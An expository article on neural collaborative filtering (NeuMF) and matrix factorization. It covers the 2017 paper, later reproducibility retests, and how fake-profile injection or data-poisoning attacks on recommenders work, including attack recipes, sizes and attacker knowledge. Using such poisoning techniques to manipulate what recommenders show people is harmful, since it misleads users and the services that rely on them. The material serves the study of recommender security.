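# Neural collaborative filtering and the manipulation of deep recommender systems

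## How collaborative filtering works and what a fake profile is

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) is a method for building recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, products or posts to show each person. It passes learned numbers for the person and the item through a neural network, which outputs a score for how likely the person is to choose the item. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and researchers have since often built on it and used it to study how recommenders can be manipulated. Such a recommender learns from what its users do, so someone who opens enough accounts and uses them to watch or buy carefully chosen items can change what it recommends to everyone else.

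Both the method and the attacks rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users. The main alternative uses descriptions of items, such as a film's genre and cast. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky trace the term to the developers of Tapestry, a mail filter that Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory ran in the early 1990s. They say a major appeal of collaborative filtering is that it works in any domain, since it needs only past behaviour. For the same reason, it cannot predict who will like a new item, which has no recorded behaviour.

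### The matrix and its zeros

Collaborative filtering starts with a table called the user-item matrix, which has one row per user and one column per item. Xiangnan He and colleagues put a 1 in a cell if there is a record of that user interacting with that item, and a 0 otherwise. One of their two test sets, MovieLens-1M, has 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users of 3,706 films from a film-rating site, which leaves about 95.5% of the cells at 0. They discarded the star values, so one-star and five-star ratings both became a 1.

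Such data, which records clicks, purchases or viewings, is called implicit feedback, whereas star ratings are explicit feedback. Hu and colleagues, who built a television recommender, point out that its zeros are ambiguous, because someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may not know it exists. The ones are also unreliable, since a purchase may have been a gift and a viewer may have been asleep. A model still needs some examples of what people did not choose, because otherwise it could fit the data by giving every item a high score. Hu and colleagues therefore treat every zero as a negative example but give it a low weight, while He and colleagues use a random sample of the zeros.

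### Embeddings and the dot product

Matrix factorization (MF) gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It scores a user-item pair by the dot product of their embeddings, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For example, if a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a film with the embedding (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A film with the embedding (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27, so the first film ranks higher for this user.

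Nobody sets these numbers by hand or decides what each position means. Training adjusts them until the scores come out near 1 where the matrix has a 1 and near 0 where it has a 0. In the version of Hu and colleagues, where *x* is the user's embedding and *y* the item's, training minimises the sum over all cells of

*c* × (*p* − *x* · *y*)²

plus a penalty that keeps the embeddings small. Here *p* is the 1 or 0 in the cell and *c* is its weight, which grows with the amount of recorded activity. Real embeddings are longer than two numbers; Hu and colleagues give 20 to 200 as typical.

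Every user's score for an item depends on the item's single embedding. Each row with a 1 in a film's column, real or fake, therefore helps determine the film's score for every other user. NCF keeps the embeddings but replaces the fixed dot product with a function learned from the data.

### Top-K lists and two different hit ratios

Users see only a short list of the K items with the highest scores among those they have not yet tried. K is often 10 in research. Papers use "hit ratio", abbreviated HR@10, for two quite different measurements on such lists.

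Xiangnan He and colleagues measured accuracy with the test hit ratio. They hid each user's most recent interaction, trained their models on the rest, and then ranked the hidden item among 100 random items the user had not interacted with. The test hit ratio is the share of users whose hidden item ranked in the top 10. Random ranking would score about 0.1, and their models reach roughly 0.7 on MovieLens-1M.

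The target hit ratio measures the success of an attack. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, define it as the fraction of real users who have the attacker's chosen item in their top K, out of the whole catalogue. The numbers here are far smaller, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. With 6,040 users and lists of ten there are 60,400 places to fill, and 3,706 films to fill them with. The average film gets about 16 places, which puts it in front of 0.27% of users. In general the target hit ratios of all N items add up to K, so their average is K/N, here 10/3,706 = 0.0027. (Huang and colleagues give the sum as 1, but by their own definition it is K.)

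Most films are below that average, presumably because popular films fill most of the places. In the smaller MovieLens-100K set, with 1,682 films, the average is 0.0059. Ten films that Huang and colleagues drew at random started at 0.0025, and ten unpopular ones started at 0. Multiples can therefore be misleading, since a film that rises from 0.0003 to 0.0027 reaches nine times as many people but only matches the average for the larger set.

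### The injection attack

In an injection attack, the attacker adds fake profiles to the training data. A fake profile is an account and its interactions, which form one more row in the matrix. The row has entries for the target item, which the attacker wants to promote, and for some filler items, which make the account's tastes resemble those of real users. Older papers call this attack shilling, and newer ones often call it data poisoning.

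Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, give the example of a bookshop that predicts Alice's ratings from the customer whose ratings are most like hers. That customer, whose ratings correlate with hers at 0.94, gave a certain book 2 out of 5, so the shop predicts a 2 for Alice. The book's author, Eve, then adds three fake profiles that all give it a 5. One of them happens to correlate with Alice's ratings at 1.00. Its ratings of other books (the filler ratings) make it her nearest neighbour, so its rating of Eve's book (the target rating) raises Alice's predicted rating from 2 to 5.

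Attackers may also want to demote an item, which is called a nuke attack, while promoting one is called a push attack. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) adds vandalism, which aims to make the recommendations so poor that people stop using the service. Most research covers only promotion, on the grounds that an attacker can bury an item by promoting others above it. This is true, but it can take more work than promoting a single item, since an item in third place on a list of ten drops off only when eight others have overtaken it.

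Researchers usually state the attack size as a percentage of the real users. In their review *Shilling attacks against collaborative recommender systems*, Si and Li (2018) put the usual range at 1% to 15%. They explain that creating accounts takes more effort than adding ratings, because registration tends to require a human being, whereas a program can add the ratings. An attack size of 1% means 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M but would mean a million on a service with 100 million users, so a percentage that looks modest in an experiment may represent a very large attack in practice.

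### What the attacker knows

Attackers are usually classified from white-box to black-box by how much they know about the recommender, but authors draw the lines differently. In *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a white-box attacker knows the structure and parameters of the victim model (the recommender under attack), a gray-box attacker knows its algorithm but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither structure nor parameters. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) also counts access to part of the training data as gray-box. Its black-box attacker can only supply inputs and see the resulting recommendations, perhaps with some auxiliary data.

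The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" are ambiguous because they can describe what an attacker knows about the model or about the data. In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) assume an attacker who may know nothing about the victim model but holds all or part of its training data. This attack is black-box if the term refers to knowledge of the model, and gray-box if it refers to knowledge of the data. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the data, finds fake profiles that work against the surrogate, and injects them in the hope that they will also work against the victim. The profiles have no effect until the victim model next trains on data that includes them.

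*A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* regards only the black-box case as realistic. Tang and colleagues describe their assumption as a worst case and defend it by pointing to public data, such as Amazon product reviews and Twitter follower lists. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about ratings on Amazon and Yelp. The defence seems stronger for reviews than for the clicks and viewing histories that implicit-feedback models train on, since services generally keep those private.

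Injecting fake profiles is different from tampering with real users' histories, which Huang and colleagues call profile pollution. They describe a version that uses cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to a site where the visitor is logged in. This changes the recommender's data about that one visitor, and the attacker has to reach each victim separately. Tang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their study as a matter of ordinary account security. Injecting fake profiles requires no break-in, because the attacker uses the service as any customer could.

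### The early hand-made attacks

Si and Li date the first studies of attacks on collaborative filtering to 2002. The early attacks followed hand-written rules, without optimization. In a random attack, the fake profile gives the target item the top rating and its filler items random ratings centred on the average for the whole site. The average attack instead centres each filler rating on that item's own average, which requires more knowledge. A bandwagon attack includes some very popular items in the filler so that the fake profile overlaps with many real users. Williams and colleagues rate it nearly as effective as the average attack, and anyone can find out which items are popular.

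With implicit feedback, every rating becomes a 1, so the random and average attacks are identical and the attacker chooses only which items to interact with. The random and bandwagon attacks are still the standard baselines in work on neural recommenders.

Lam and Riedl (2004) reported the best-known early experiment in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. They belonged to the Minnesota group that operates MovieLens, and used 999,799 of its ratings, given by 7,463 users to 3,404 films. They picked 22 target films with between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and injected 25, 50 or 100 fake users, equal to 0.3% to 1.3% of the number of real users. Half of the runs used random attacks and half used average attacks. The recommenders were neighbour-based, which was common at the time. A user-user system predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of the 20 most similar people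 who have rated it, while an item-item system uses the person's own ratings of the 20 most similar films.

Half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl counted how many of the 22 targets appeared in a user's top 40. The table gives their results for promotion with 100 fake users. The last column shows the starting values raised by the percentages they report.

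| System | Attack | Average rise in predicted rating (1–5 scale) | Targets in a user's top 40, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| User-user | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
| Item-item | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Item-item | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

On the user-user system, the average target hit ratio across the 22 films for lists of 40 rose from about 0.03 to about 0.52, with fake users making up little more than 1% of the population. The item-item system changed far less. On that system, the average attack raised predicted ratings much more than the random attack did but placed fewer targets in the top 40, and a random attack meant to demote the targets made them appear more often. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain the reversal.

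In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues suggest that the two systems differ because an attacker writes all of a fake user's row but can only add entries to an item's column, where real users' ratings remain. This protection is only partial. Williams and colleagues built fake profiles around a group of well-known horror films and aimed them at people who liked such films. An attack size of 1% raised the item-item system's predictions for those people by about 0.6 of a point. Some of the resistance that Lam and Riedl measured therefore depended on the combination of that system and those two recipes, which complicates any claim that one type of recommender is safer than another.

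Lam and Riedl also found that, on the user-user system, the fewer ratings a film had, the more an attack increased its appearances in the top 40. This is a problem because new products have few ratings and are the ones sellers most want to promote. The attacks hardly changed overall accuracy. The average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 of a point, although Lam and Riedl note that researchers sometimes treat differences of that size between algorithms as significant. They left open whether an operator could spot an attack that way. These particular attacks would have been easy to catch by other means, since every fake user rated every film in the catalogue, with no regard for disguise or effort.

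Both of these systems compute their predictions directly from the raw ratings, including the fake ones. Williams and colleagues expected that first condensing the rows into a learned model would dilute the fakes. They tested a system that does this by sorting users into overlapping groups with a statistical method called probabilistic latent semantic analysis. Under the horror-film attack, its predictions shifted less than those of either neighbour-based system, and the shift levelled off once the attack size passed 5%.

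## The neural collaborative filtering model of 2017

By 2017 neural networks had become the usual tool for recognising images and speech, but in recommender systems they mostly had a supporting role. Researchers used them to turn a film's description or a song's audio into numbers, then still used the dot product of matrix factorization (MF). Xiangnan He and colleagues replaced the dot product with a neural network. Their framework, NCF, contains three models. GMF is a weighted dot product, MLP is a multilayer network that works on joined embeddings, and NeuMF combines the two.

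### The case against the dot product

A dot product gives every position in the embeddings the same weight. "Neural Collaborative Filtering" argues that this is too rigid to capture the patterns in people's choices. It notes that MF predicts ratings better with two extra terms, one for how generously each user rates and one for how well liked each item is. Since this small change to the formula helps, a formula learned from the data might help more.

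The paper's main illustration has four users. It measures the similarity of two users by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. The histories below produce the similarities in the example.

| User | Items chosen | Similarity to user 1 | To user 2 | To user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, E | – | 0.50 | 0.40 |
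| 2 | B, C | 0.50 | – | 0.67 |
| 3 | B, C, D | 0.40 | 0.67 | – |
| 4 | A, C, D, E | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Suppose each user's embedding has only two numbers. It is then an arrow on a flat sheet, and if all the arrows are equally long, the dot product of two of them depends only on the angle between them. Among the first three users, 2 and 3 are the most alike and 1 and 3 the least, so user 2's arrow has to lie between the other two. Angles of 0°, 60° and 108° for users 1, 2 and 3 fit this order. User 4 is more like user 1 than user 2 is (0.6 against 0.5), so the fourth arrow must lie within 60° of the first, on either side. Anywhere in that range, it is closer to user 2's arrow than to user 3's. But user 4 has more in common with user 3, so the model ranks users 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

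He and colleagues admit that longer embeddings would also fix this, but warn that they can overfit, which means that the model fits its training data closely but predicts new choices less well. The admission weakens the example a good deal, because three numbers per user are already enough to make the dot products match all six similarities exactly, and the models in their experiments have between 8 and 64. It is also unclear why MF should reproduce Jaccard similarities at all, since training fits it to the ones and zeros of the user-item matrix. The example shows that a fixed formula can be a handicap when embeddings are very short, but not whether it is one in practice.

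### Identities and embedding tables

The three models have the same two inputs, one-hot vectors that identify a user and an item. A one-hot vector has a 1 in one position and 0s in all the others. On MovieLens-1M, the user vector has 6,040 positions and the film vector has 3,706. The first layer multiplies each vector by an embedding table, which has one row for every user or item. Because only one entry in the vector is 1, the multiplication selects a single row of the table, which is the embedding.

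A program can look up the row of numbers for a user or item directly. He and colleagues present this step as a network layer because the input could also carry other information, such as a description of the item, which would help with items that nobody has tried yet. Their own experiments use only the identities of users and items. The model therefore stores nothing about a particular person except their row of numbers, and a fake account gets a row in the same way as a real one.

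### GMF

Generalized matrix factorization (GMF) stays closest to MF. With *x* for the user's embedding and *y* for the item's, its score is

*s* = σ(*h* · (*x* ⊙ *y*))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the numbers in matching positions without adding them up. The list *h* has one weight for each position, learned in training, so some positions can count more than others. The sigmoid function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so the score can represent the probability that the user chooses the item. If every weight is 1 and the sigmoid is removed, GMF is identical to MF.

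One exercise in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Neural Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Ranking*, is to show that GMF can produce exactly the scores of a plain dot product with embeddings of the same length. Multiplying the item's embedding by the weights in advance reduces GMF's weighted sum to a plain dot product. The sigmoid does not change the order of the items, because it always rises with its input. GMF therefore differs from older forms of MF mainly in how He and colleagues trained it.

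### MLP

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) places the two embeddings end to end and passes the joined list through a stack of hidden layers. With three of them, the calculation is

*z*₀ = [*x*, *y*]

*z*₁ = ReLU(*W*₁*z*₀ + *b*₁)

*z*₂ = ReLU(*W*₂*z*₁ + *b*₂)

*z*₃ = ReLU(*W*₃*z*₂ + *b*₃)

*s* = σ(*h* · *z*₃)

Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below, with weights from *W*, and adds a constant from *b*. The function ReLU then keeps the result if it is positive and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. He and colleagues also tried two smoother functions. ReLU did slightly better than the hyperbolic tangent and clearly better than the sigmoid, whose units can get stuck near 0 or 1 and stop learning.

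The layers narrow towards the top, on the theory that a small layer has to pick out more abstract features. In the smallest version they have 32, 16 and 8 units. He and colleagues describe a model's size by the width of its last hidden layer, which they call the number of predictive factors, so this version has 8 factors. In their paper, its embeddings have 16 numbers each, which makes the joined list 32 long. But the example settings in their released code have embeddings of 32 numbers and a joined list of 64 below the same three layers. Cornac (2018), an open-source library of recommender models, uses these settings by default. Two studies of a model with "8 factors" may therefore have tested embeddings of different lengths.

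The hidden layers make the recommendations personal. Without them, the score before the sigmoid is a weighted sum of the user's numbers plus a weighted sum of the item's numbers. The user's part adds the same amount to every item's score, so it cannot affect their order, and everyone gets the same ranking. Stacking layers without ReLU would not help, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With ReLU, whether a unit is on depends on the user and the item together, so an item's numbers can affect the score for one user but not for another.

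### NeuMF, with one score worked by hand

Neural matrix factorization (NeuMF) runs GMF and the MLP side by side and joins their results just before the final score:

*s* = σ(*h* · [*x* ⊙ *y*, *z*₃])

The two halves have separate embeddings. The vectors *x* and *y* belong to the GMF half, while *z*₃ is the output of the top layer of a tower that starts from a second pair, *x*′ and *y*′. He and colleagues considered letting the halves share one pair, but that would force both to use embeddings of the same length, and the best length for one half may not suit the other.

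A small NeuMF with invented weights shows how GMF and the MLP combine. The GMF embeddings are those of the earlier dot-product example, (0.9, 0.1) for the user and (0.8, 0.3) for the film. The MLP embeddings are (0.5, 0.2) for the user and (0.4, 0.6) for the film, and the MLP has one hidden layer of two units.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GMF half | 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.3 | (0.72, 0.03) |
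| MLP half, joined embeddings | user's numbers, then film's | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) |
| First hidden unit, weights (1, 0, 1, −0.5), constant 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second hidden unit, weights (−1, 1, 0, 0.5), constant −0.1 | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Both halves joined | | (0.72, 0.03, 0.6, 0) |
| Output weights (1, 1, 0.5, 2) | 0.72 + 0.03 + 0.30 + 0 | 1.05 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹·⁰⁵) | 0.74 |

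The GMF half contributes 0.75, the same as the plain dot product, and the MLP half adds 0.30. The second hidden unit contributes nothing for this user because its sum is −0.1. For another user whose MLP embedding is (0.2, 0.2), the unit's sum would be 0.2, and it would add 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the total. The film's last number, 0.6, is an input to that sum, so it raises the second user's score through this unit but not the first user's.

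Although NeuMF is a deep model, nearly all of its parameters are in the embedding tables. MovieLens-1M has 9,746 users and films combined. At 8 factors, with the embedding lengths in the paper, each user or film has 8 parameters for the GMF half and 16 for the MLP half, which comes to 233,904 for the whole dataset. The hidden layers and the output have about 1,700 parameters, less than 1% of the total. All users and films share those 1,700, while each row of the tables belongs to one user or film.

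### Training

In the work of Hu and colleagues, training minimised the squared difference between the score and the 1 or 0 in the matrix. He and colleagues argue that squared error suits quantities that scatter around a central value in a bell curve, whereas a cell can only be 1 or 0. They therefore treat the score as a probability and use the log loss, also called binary cross-entropy. For a cell with the value *p* and the score *s*, it is

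−*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)

and training minimises the sum over all the examples. If the user in the miniature model did watch the film, the score of 0.74 costs −log 0.74 = 0.30. If the cell is a 0, it costs −log 0.26 = 1.35. The penalty climbs steeply for confident mistakes, and a score of 0.99 for a 0 would cost 4.6.

For every recorded interaction, the training program randomly draws four items the user has not interacted with and treats them as zeros. It draws new ones in each pass through the data. On MovieLens-1M, this gives about 4 million zeros per pass, out of 21.4 million empty cells. Each item is equally likely to be drawn, regardless of popularity, so the average film is drawn more than a thousand times per pass. A film that only five people have watched therefore gets about 200 zeros for each recorded interaction, and training pushes its scores down for most users.

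He and colleagues tuned the number of zeros per interaction and settled on four. One was too few, and roughly three to six gave the best results. On their second data set, from the image-sharing site Pinterest, accuracy began to fall above seven. They present the freedom to choose this number as an advantage over pairwise training, which compares each chosen item with one unchosen item and raises the difference between their scores. GMF with one zero per interaction did about as well as an MF model trained pairwise, and it did significantly better with more zeros.

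NeuMF is harder to train than its parts because training improves the parameters step by step and can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The starting point therefore matters. He and colleagues first trained GMF and the MLP separately, from random parameters, until they stopped improving. They then copied both sets of parameters into NeuMF, multiplied the output weights of each half by 0.5, and trained the whole model together. The factor of 0.5 means that NeuMF starts by averaging the two trained models' scores before applying the sigmoid.

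He and colleagues used Adam for the separate training, which adjusts the step size for each parameter as training proceeds. They used plain gradient descent for the joint training because Adam relies on a running record of earlier steps, and they had saved only the models' parameters. Most of the improvement came in the first ten passes. After that, NeuMF's training loss kept falling while its recommendations got worse, a sign of overfitting.

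### The original experiments

He and colleagues tested the models on MovieLens-1M and on Pinterest data, where a 1 means that a user has pinned an image to a personal board. More than a fifth of the users in the original Pinterest collection had only one pin. He and colleagues kept only users with at least 20, which left 55,187 users, 9,916 images and 1,500,809 pins, so 99.73% of the cells in the user-image matrix are 0. MovieLens-1M has the same minimum of 20 ratings per user, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the models work for people who have just joined.

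The test was the one described earlier, in which each model ranks a user's hidden last choice among 100 random items. The reported measures were the hit ratio for the top 10 and NDCG, which gives more credit for a higher place. A hit in first place counts 1, and one in tenth place about 0.29.

The main baselines were two versions of MF. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) trains MF pairwise. eALS, published in 2016 by a group including He, fits MF to all the zeros using squared error and gives more weight to the zeros of popular items. He and colleagues also tested a standard item-item system, which did worse than the MF and NCF models. They left out later item-item models such as SLIM, arguing that any difference in performance might come from how a model represents users.

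NeuMF came first on both data sets. On average it beat eALS by 4.5% and BPR by 4.9%, and its lead was statistically significant at every list length from 1 to 10. These gains are relative, so on a test hit ratio of about 0.7, a gain of 4.5% is about three percentage points. GMF and the MLP were also strong, though it is hard to tell which is better. GMF was slightly ahead in the main comparison, but the MLP was ahead in the training curves for 8 factors on MovieLens.

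Comparing models with equal numbers of factors somewhat favours NeuMF. An MF model with 8 factors has 8 numbers for each user, while NeuMF with 8 factors has 24. This advantage cannot explain the result on Pinterest, because NeuMF with 8 factors beat both versions of MF with 64 factors. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues disputed whether the rival models were tuned well enough.

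To find out whether depth helps, He and colleagues trained the MLP with zero to four hidden layers. The table gives its test hit ratios for the smallest and largest models.

| Hidden layers | MovieLens, 8 factors | MovieLens, 64 factors | Pinterest, 8 factors | Pinterest, 64 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.453 | 0.275 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.628 | 0.687 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.855 | 0.867 |
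| 3 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.859 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.862 | 0.873 |

He and colleagues call this highly encouraging for deep models. With 8 factors on MovieLens, three hidden layers raise the test hit ratio from 0.452 to 0.671, but the first layer accounts for four fifths of that rise. The model without hidden layers is also a weak baseline, because it has to give every user the same ranking. Its results are almost the same as those from ranking items by popularity, for which Rendle and colleagues report 0.4535 on MovieLens and 0.2740 on Pinterest. Most of the apparent effect of depth therefore comes from giving users personalized rankings instead of the same one. The second, third and fourth layers together add 0.050 on MovieLens with 8 factors and 0.020 with 64, and the gains on Pinterest are smaller still.

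He and colleagues also stacked layers without ReLU and got much worse results. They take this as evidence that non-linear layers bring the improvement. The algebra supports this conclusion, because a stack without ReLU cannot personalise its rankings, however many layers it has.

Separate pre-training was important for the larger versions of NeuMF. These are the test hit ratios on MovieLens, with the three-layer MLP's for comparison.

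| Factors | MLP alone | NeuMF without pre-training | NeuMF with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.671 | 0.688 | 0.684 |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| 32 | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.726 |
| 64 | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.730 |

At 64 factors, pre-training raises NeuMF's test hit ratio from 0.705 to 0.730, or a hit for about 150 more of the 6,040 MovieLens users. Without pre-training, NeuMF is barely better than the three-layer MLP and slightly worse than the four-layer MLP, which scores 0.707. So in the largest models, the benefit of combining the two halves depends almost entirely on training them separately first. Averaged over all sizes and both measures, pre-training improves results by 2.2% on MovieLens and 1.1% on Pinterest. At 8 factors on MovieLens it makes results slightly worse, and the notes with the released code recommend it mainly for large models.

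How high all these figures are depends on the small pool of candidates. Dive into Deep Learning trains a small NeuMF on MovieLens-100K with a pairwise objective and ranks each user's hidden film against all the films that user has not rated. The hidden film makes the top 50 for about 35% of users. The top 50 is about 3% of that catalogue, whereas the top 10 of 101 candidates is about 10%, so the full ranking is a much stricter test. The textbook adds that the best model under one test may not be the best under the other.

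### How the design became a standard

Part of NCF's appeal was that a large enough multilayer perceptron can approximate any continuous function, so it seemed that a learned formula should do at least as well as a fixed one. Rendle and colleagues reject this reasoning, but say that it made NCF "the model of choice for comparison" in many studies of recommenders.

The design was also easy to use because it needs only pairs of user and item IDs, which any set of ratings or clicks can supply. He and colleagues released their code and the exact split of both data sets into training and test items, including a fixed list of random items for each user (99 in the released files, although the paper says 100), so other researchers could compare new models directly with the published figures. By April 2025, 658 GitHub users had made their own copies of the code.

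Researchers could also replace one part of the model and keep the rest. *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2021) adapts the design to federated learning, in which the training data stay on users' devices. *BERT and CNN integrated Neural Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2025) adds a language model and a convolutional network.

Surveys confirm that NeuMF became widely used. Ivanova, Lashinin and colleagues (2023), in *RecBaselines2023*, recorded which models 903 papers from 2010 to 2022 had used in their comparisons, and NeuMF was among the most popular. They had to merge entries because papers variously call the model NCF, NeuCF or NeuMF. They found the papers by following citations from a few well-known models, so the sample is not random. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 50 papers published from 2020 to 2025 in the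 reproducibility track of the main recommender conference. Of the 186 algorithms in those papers, only six appeared ten times or more, and NeuMF was one of them. Outside recommendation, *Hypergraph Representation Learning with Hyperlink Random Effects* (2026) uses NeuMF as a comparison method for predicting which members belong to a group in a network.

MLPerf, a consortium of companies and universities that measures how quickly computer systems can train standard models, chose NCF to represent recommendation among its first seven tasks (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019). Systems had to reach a test hit ratio of 0.635 on MovieLens-20M, a set of 20 million ratings. Mattson and colleagues say that commercial recommenders, like NCF, consist of large embedding tables followed by simple layers, but that the dataset was too small for a realistic test because it could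 fit entirely in memory.

The consortium's advisers on recommendation included researchers from Google, Facebook and Netflix. In *Developing a Recommendation Benchmark for MLPerf Training and Inference*, Wu, Burke and colleagues (2020) report the advisers' view that MovieLens is a poor showcase for deep learning because it contains only user and item identities, for which a more classical method would often suffice. Industrial models often use hundreds of user and item features, and large companies' data sets can be 10 to 1,000 times the size of those MLPerf was considering.

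Huang and colleagues chose to attack NeuMF in 2021 because they regarded NCF as a general framework for deep recommenders, and they say this choice involves no loss of generality. That claim seems too strong. Many commercial systems also use embedding tables and a learned scoring function, but NeuMF represents users and items only by their IDs and learns about them only from recorded behaviour. An attacker who can add behaviour therefore has more influence over NeuMF than over a system that also uses descriptions, prices or the age of an account.

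## The 2020 retest against plain matrix factorization

Three years after NCF appeared, Rendle and colleagues at Google repeated the original comparison with carefully tuned MF. MF's dot product beat the neural models on almost every measure, which raised doubts about whether the learned formula was worth having.

They reused the data splits and evaluation code of He and colleagues. Their version of MF adds a constant for each user and each item to the dot product, and trains with the same log loss and the same kind of randomly drawn zeros as NeuMF. They changed the tuning by holding back one more interaction per user as validation data, which they used only to choose the step size, the number of zeros and the penalty on large embeddings. They chose eight zeros per interaction for MovieLens and ten for Pinterest, where He and colleagues had used four, and trained for 256 passes. They also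 matched models by embedding length, which removed NeuMF's advantage in size.

The table gives hit ratios on the test set for lists of ten recommendations. The last two columns come from a replication by Anelli and Di Noia (2021), *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*.

| Model | MovieLens-1M | Pinterest | MovieLens-1M, replication | Pinterest, replication |
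|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.4535 | 0.2740 | 0.4535 | 0.2743 |
| SLIM | 0.7162 | 0.8679 | 0.7164 | 0.8696 |
| iALS | 0.7111 | 0.8762 | 0.7123 | 0.8766 |
| NeuMF | 0.7093 | 0.8777 | 0.6952 | 0.8704 |
| Tuned MF | 0.7294 | 0.8895 | 0.7310 | 0.8898 |

Tuned MF beats NeuMF by 0.020 on MovieLens, or about 120 more users with a hit, and by 0.012 on Pinterest. The differences are modest, but He and colleagues had reported that NeuMF clearly won. On MovieLens, NeuMF also falls slightly behind iALS, the 2008 method of Hu and colleagues, and behind SLIM, an item-item model that He and colleagues left out.

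### The stopping point and the tuning

The NeuMF figures in the first two columns come from a rerun by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. They found 26 relevant papers on neural recommenders, published at six leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could rerun 12 with the code available. Simpler methods could outperform 11 of the 12. NCF lost to nearest-neighbour methods on one of its two data sets. On the other, it beat them but did no better than older learned models such as MF.

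Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also found a mistake in the released NCF code, which chose the number of training passes using the test data. A model's accuracy varies from pass to pass, so the best score on the test data is partly luck. They used validation data instead to decide when to stop training. Their hit ratio for NeuMF on MovieLens is 0.709, compared with a best figure of 0.730 in the original paper. The corrected stopping rule may explain some of that drop, though training runs can also differ because they start from different random numbers.

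NeuMF matches MF only with its original score of 0.730. That score comes from the largest pre-trained version, which uses 192 numbers per user, and an MF model of the same size scores 0.7294. Rendle and colleagues point out that pre-training amounts to combining two finished models, which often helps whatever the models are.

A fair objection is that nobody tuned NeuMF as thoroughly as MF. Rendle and colleagues took their NeuMF figures from earlier papers, while Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reran it with its published settings, as did Anelli and Di Noia. The NeuMF scores in the replication also match the runs without pre-training, which may explain why they are the lowest. Rendle and colleagues accept that better tuning might improve NeuMF. The retest therefore removes the evidence that NeuMF is more accurate than MF, but it is weaker evidence that NeuMF is worse.

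The effect of tuning is clearest in GMF, which can produce exactly the same scores as a dot product but did much worse in 2017 than tuned MF did in 2020. Rendle and colleagues suggest that GMF's extra weights interfere with the penalty on large embeddings. If training halves every embedding and multiplies the weights by four, the scores stay the same but the penalty falls to a quarter. Unless the weights are penalized too, the model can avoid the penalty this way and overfit. The results fit this explanation, since GMF did not improve with longer embeddings, whereas tuned MF did.

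### Why an MLP struggles to learn a dot product

A large enough MLP can in theory approximate a dot product, so it is odd that an MLP would do worse than one. To see how hard this approximation is to learn, Rendle and colleagues trained MLPs to imitate a dot product directly.

Rendle and colleagues drew user and item embeddings at random and added noise to their dot products to make artificial ratings, 100 per user. They trained MLPs with the NCF paper's three-layer design on 90% of these ratings. They then measured how much larger the MLP's typical error was than the true dot product's, both on held-out ratings and on new embeddings. They set the noise to resemble the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, so that the errors would have a familiar scale. A difference of 0.01 is large on that scale, since the contestants needed about a year to reduce the best error from 0.8712 to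 0.8616.

With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 users (11.5 million training examples), the MLP's extra error was still above 0.02. More data and wider layers helped, but Rendle and colleagues estimate that doubling the embedding length or halving the permitted error requires two to four times as much data.

The approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it doesn't specify how many examples that would take. A ReLU network builds its output from flat pieces, while the product of two numbers is a curved surface, so the network needs many pieces to approximate a single multiplication. A dot product of 128-number embeddings contains 128 multiplications. MF has these built in, so it can use all its data to learn the embeddings.

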